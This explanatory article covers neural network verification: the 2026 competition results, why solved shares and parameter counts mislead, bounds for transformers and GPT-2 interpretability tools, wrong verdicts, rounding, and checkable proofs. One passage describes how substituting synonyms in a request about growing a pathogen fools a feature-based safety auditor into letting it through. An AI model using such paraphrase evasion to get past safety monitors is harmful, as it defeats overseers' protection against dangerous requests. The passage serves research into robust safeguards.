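α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, also won in 2025. Vibecheck was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and splitting on a GPU. It matched or beat α,β-CROWN on 15 of the 24 benchmarks, and more than half of its overall deficit came from a single benchmark on traffic signs.

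### Why solved shares and parameter counts mislead

A verifier that solved 94 percent of the problems may settle a different share of the questions about another network. Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The safeNLP problems account for 61 percent of those nnenum solved.

The share of problems that verifiers solve depends heavily on which problems the people proposing each benchmark include. For two sets of image classifiers, they removed the images that a quick linear bound could already verify. For another benchmark, they picked output limits at random, which made many of the properties false.

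Parameter counts are just as unreliable as a measure of difficulty. The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on it, but there are only 18, and some of them let only one pixel change. The table compares it with other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
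|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |

The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet verifiers left many of their properties unsettled. A small input set leaves most neurons stable, however large the network is. Both the number of inputs that vary and the size of the allowed change matter. In one benchmark on indoor robots, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

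Small networks can still be hard to verify. One benchmark checks whether a small drone's controller is stable, using a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, while PyRAT, third overall, solved eight. On the traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks mostly use weights of only 1 and −1, no tool proved any property. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and the other nine remain unresolved.

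### Timeouts on networks trained for verification

A more systematic test used six image classifiers whose training was meant to make robustness provable. Their developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. Running just those queries one after another would take about 35 days.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
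|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The timeouts make it hard to tell which network is more robust. For changes of up to 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the standard one. But if all the timed-out properties were true, the wide network would be robust on 74.61 percent of the images and the standard network on 72.62 percent. A developer who changes the training method may therefore be unable to tell whether the change helped.

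The 2026 competition included 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in the original test. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and PyRAT 16.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard programs keep all the weights and bound coefficients on one GPU. If a layer has 100,000 neurons and each bound depends on 100,000 earlier values, there are 10 billion coefficients. Storing them all at once in single precision takes 40 gigabytes, more than the competition's GPUs hold, so a program running on one of those GPUs would have to process them in batches. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the matrices over several GPUs, using techniques developed for training large models. CoVeNN instead reduces the memory needed at one time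 by verifying one module after another.

### Transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, whose attention layers are difficult to bound. These layers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Fixing the state of every ReLU therefore does not make a transformer affine.

A verifier can bound the product of two variables above and below with planes. For example, if u and v both lie between −1 and 1, their product is at most 1 + u − v and at most 1 − u + v. At u = v = 0, both planes allow a value of 1, but the product is 0. Attention contains many such products, and the errors pass from layer to layer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) suggests that existing planes may be too loose for real-world models, and develops a tighter construction.

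The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their developers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with an alternative. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, each of which lets every pixel change by one brightness level. The benchmark leaves out images that quick bounds can verify or that can be attacked successfully.

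### What researchers have proved about language models

Recent work on language models mostly uses GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same when these vectors change slightly. The method estimates the effect from the network's slopes and widens the result by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 percent of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. However, checks by sampling and gradient attacks showed that this factor was not always large enough. A factor of 2 removed the errors found in these checks but lowered the certified share to 40 percent. These certificates are weaker than a proof because the factor is justified by tests, not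 a theorem.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove bounds for single layers of language models. They study tools that researchers use to interpret a model, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that reconstructs a layer's values from a short list of active features, each with a readable label. If the reconstruction is inaccurate, the labels may describe something the model is not computing.

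Their method works as follows:

1. Take a sentence and variants of it, such as the same sentence with synonyms.
2. Record the values that these sentences produce at one layer, and build a continuous set around them.
3. Use a verifier to bound the largest difference between the original values and the reconstruction anywhere in this set.
4. Search for a large difference with an attack, which shows how much of the bound could be due to looseness.

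For the first layer of GPT-2, the proved difference was typically below 1 in every coordinate, similar to how much the model's internal values shifted when the sentence changed. The proved differences grew in later layers. Loose bounds were not the only cause, since the attacks also found larger differences there. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the proved difference by about 90 percent.

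Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features provably stayed active throughout the set. Ladner and Althoff think this is partly because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases.

The bounds apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's input set from sampled values, so they have not proved that the earlier layers always produce values inside it. To cover a whole model, they propose a chain of assume-guarantee proofs, with one box of allowed inputs for each block of layers. If a block's outputs do not fit inside the next box, the developer can compute tighter bounds, enlarge that box or retrain a block. The sets they can currently handle are too small for this chain, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the set would have to be about five times larger.

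### Does formal proof matter for deployed language models?

Ladner and Althoff also verified interpretation tools for a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, again layer by layer. They state that verifiers do not yet scale to full language models, and that bounds carried through many layers often become too loose to be useful. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, more than 3,000 times as many as the GPT-2 version in their experiments.

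Even with faster verifiers, the number of possible inputs would remain an obstacle. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs the model without reading its weights would, in the worst case, have to try every input. It recommends restricting proofs to sets of text with a compact description, such as all sentences that follow a certain grammar. A verifier that reads the weights can avoid trying each input, but it still needs a description of the set that its bounding method can use.

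The same paper questions whether limiting a model's slope everywhere would solve the problem. Slope limits become looser with every layer, and they prevent attention from focusing sharply on particular tokens, which some tasks require. The postcondition is also a problem because nobody has mathematically defined a harmful or misleading answer.

Proof is more useful for small components with a narrow task. The safeNLP classifiers, for example, detect requests for medical advice or questions about whether a chatbot is human. Their developers suggest using such classifiers to screen text before it reaches a larger model. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and each property requires the classifier to give the right answer for every vector in a box around a sentence's paraphrases. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems within 20 seconds each, proving 418 properties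 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs cover the classifier but not the translation from text to vectors, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces.

A guarantee is also valuable when someone is looking for weaknesses. Ladner and Althoff describe a safety auditor that uses a model's active features to decide whether to block a request. For one sentence about growing a pathogen, the features correctly indicate the danger. When synonyms are substituted, the features indicate workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let the request through. Only a proof could rule out such cases for a whole set of paraphrases, and so far the proofs are too weak to do so.

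### Wrong and unsupported verdicts

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. Besides the errors in the results table, the 2026 organisers counted 14 for SuperSimple, ten for ACT and two for SobolBox. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

These counts combine false properties declared proved with failures reported without a valid counterexample. On safeNLP, where NeuralSAT had 86 of its 94 errors, it correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties, so at most 28 of those 86 errors concern true properties and at least 58 concern false ones. The published counts do not show how many of the errors on false properties were false proofs.

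If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in the 94 cases it got wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

Other errors may have gone unnoticed. When tools disagree, the one that reports a failure must provide a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if nobody finds one. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received the highest score. The benchmark's developers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed almost all the cases with known counterexamples. ACT's lead could come from better bounds or undetected errors.

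The scoring can reward guesses, since a guess gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks by reporting a property as true when the outputs it sampled satisfied it.

### Benchmarks with known answers

The organisers include problems with known answers to catch errors that disagreements between tools miss. SAT ReLU contains 100 networks built from logical formulas, much like those in the NP-hardness proof. Half of the formulas have a satisfying assignment. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100. CORA made one error and SuperSimple made 14.

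SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks are unlikely to find, so a verifier that wrongly reports a proof is more likely to be caught. SuperSimple, which relies on such attacks to find failures, found none of the hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, proved 14 of the 60 properties, found counterexamples to 45 and got one wrong. Vibecheck solved six fewer problems but scored higher because it made no errors. NeuralSAT made eight errors here despite its perfect result on SAT ReLU, so passing one such benchmark is limited evidence that a tool is sound.

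Independent checks become more important as AI systems write more of the code. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) examined whether language models can write the components that compute bounds, and found that the generated code often contained syntax or structural errors. Code that runs can still be unsound, because its bounds must be valid for infinitely many input sets. Vibecheck shows how much AI-written verifiers have improved since then, but its clean record covers only the competition's problems.

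### Rounding errors

A verifier can also be wrong because of rounding. The proofs for the example network used the condition a + b ≤ 2, which is true for real numbers but can fail in single precision. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.25 × 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000007, single precision rounds a up to 1 + 2⁻²³ and b to 1 − 2⁻²⁴. These stored values add up to about 0.00000006 more than 2.

Such a small error does not break the property "y is at most 5", because the true maximum is 4. A property with no margin, such as "y is at most 4", could fail on a computer even though its proof is correct for real numbers. Rounding errors can also add up in larger networks, and Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a network to exploit them.

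A verifier can account for its own rounding errors, for instance by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say its bounds are sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Rounding outward covers errors in the verifier's own arithmetic, but the deployed network may still add numbers in a different order or use a different precision.

Quantisation can make the gap much larger, because the deployed network has different weights from the verified one. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes to analyse this difference. In the example, suppose storing the two output weights with fewer digits changes each by at most 0.05. Since c is at most 1 and d at most 2, the output changes by at most 0.05 × (1 + 2) = 0.15. The maximum is then at most 4.15, so "y is at most 5" still holds and needs no new proof.

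### How the competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also complicates checking a reported counterexample by running the network on it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. In the example network, the input (1.00001, 1.00001) gives y = 4.00006. The input lies just outside the square, so it does not disprove "y is at most 4", but a tolerance of 0.0001 would let it count. One tool could then prove the property while another received credit for disproving it.

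The 2026 rules require the input to meet the precondition exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore the output that the tool itself reported. There are three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools.
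- Otherwise the verdict is wrong and costs 150 points.

The reference program also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the limit might get a different verdict on another system. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise that makes the competition's decisions reproducible but cannot settle such cases for every computer.

### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier reports that a property holds, there is no counterexample to run, so the verifier has to provide other evidence. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct. A verifier can instead produce a proof, which a much simpler program called a proof checker examines. Users then need to trust only the checker.

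For a verifier that splits on neurons, the proof can be a tree of cases with a list of multipliers for each final case. Suppose the verifier splits the example on b to prove that y is at most 5. When b is inactive, it knows that:

- c ≤ a/2
- d ≤ a
- a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
- x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1

Multiplying these five inequalities by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 and adding them gives 2c + d ≤ 4. Since y = 2c + d, this case contains no counterexample. The checker needs only the five multipliers and a little arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities is contradictory.

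The checker also confirms that the cases cover all possibilities and that each inequality is justified. The first inequality, for instance, depends on an earlier conclusion that the pre-activation of c lies between −1 and 1 in this case. Each such conclusion, or lemma, needs its own proof, and large networks can require hundreds of thousands of lemmas.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shorten these proofs in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Their method works back from each final contradiction and keeps only the lemmas used to derive it. It then looks for contradictions that hold by a margin and drops lemmas that can be removed without losing the contradiction. The table shows averages for a proof-producing version of Marabou, before and after minimization. Proof size is the number of multiplier lists.

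| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 s | 66 → 8 s |
| Controller safety | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 s | 14 → 3 s |
| MNIST digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 s | 1,633 → 266 s |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

Before the proofs were shortened, checking one for the digit classifier took longer on average than verification. Shortening the proofs adds some time to verification but makes checking about five to nine times faster. Both sets of figures include the time spent producing proofs, so they do not show how fast Marabou would be if it produced none.

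Memory was the more serious problem. On 180 ACAS Xu problems, the original version solved 123 and ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on the other 57. Removing unused lemmas during the search raised the number solved to 151, and the remaining 29 timed out after five hours. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition within 116 seconds per problem, but they used GPUs and did not have to supply proofs. The largest networks Isac and colleagues tested had seven layers of 250 ReLUs.

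*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that verifiers also have to switch off any optimisation that their proof format does not support. The paper proposes proving the property on a smaller network that stands in for the original, which could also make the proof shorter.

The checker can have bugs as well. Marabou's built-in checker is ordinary software, but researchers have written another in Imandra, a language that lets them prove a program correct. *PICID* (2025) reports only one known formally verified checker for neural network proofs, and describes it as limited to small networks because it does not support common optimisations. The PICID tool translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers for logic solvers can read.

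*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) avoids rounding in the check by storing every number as an exact fraction. To prove that a set of inequalities is contradictory, the verifier supplies a multiplier for each one. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel when it adds the multiplied inequalities, and that the result is impossible, such as 0 ≤ −1. For a problem with d variables, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero. The work is theoretical and uses small worked examples instead of trained networks.

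Checking an exact certificate would catch a bug or a rounding error in the verifier. But the certificate applies to the network as a function on real numbers, so a company that deploys a rounded or quantised version also needs a bound on how far that version's outputs can differ from those of the real-number network.

Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to require proofs for true properties. Under that rule, ACT's 200 verdicts on the vision transformers would count only if a checker could confirm them.
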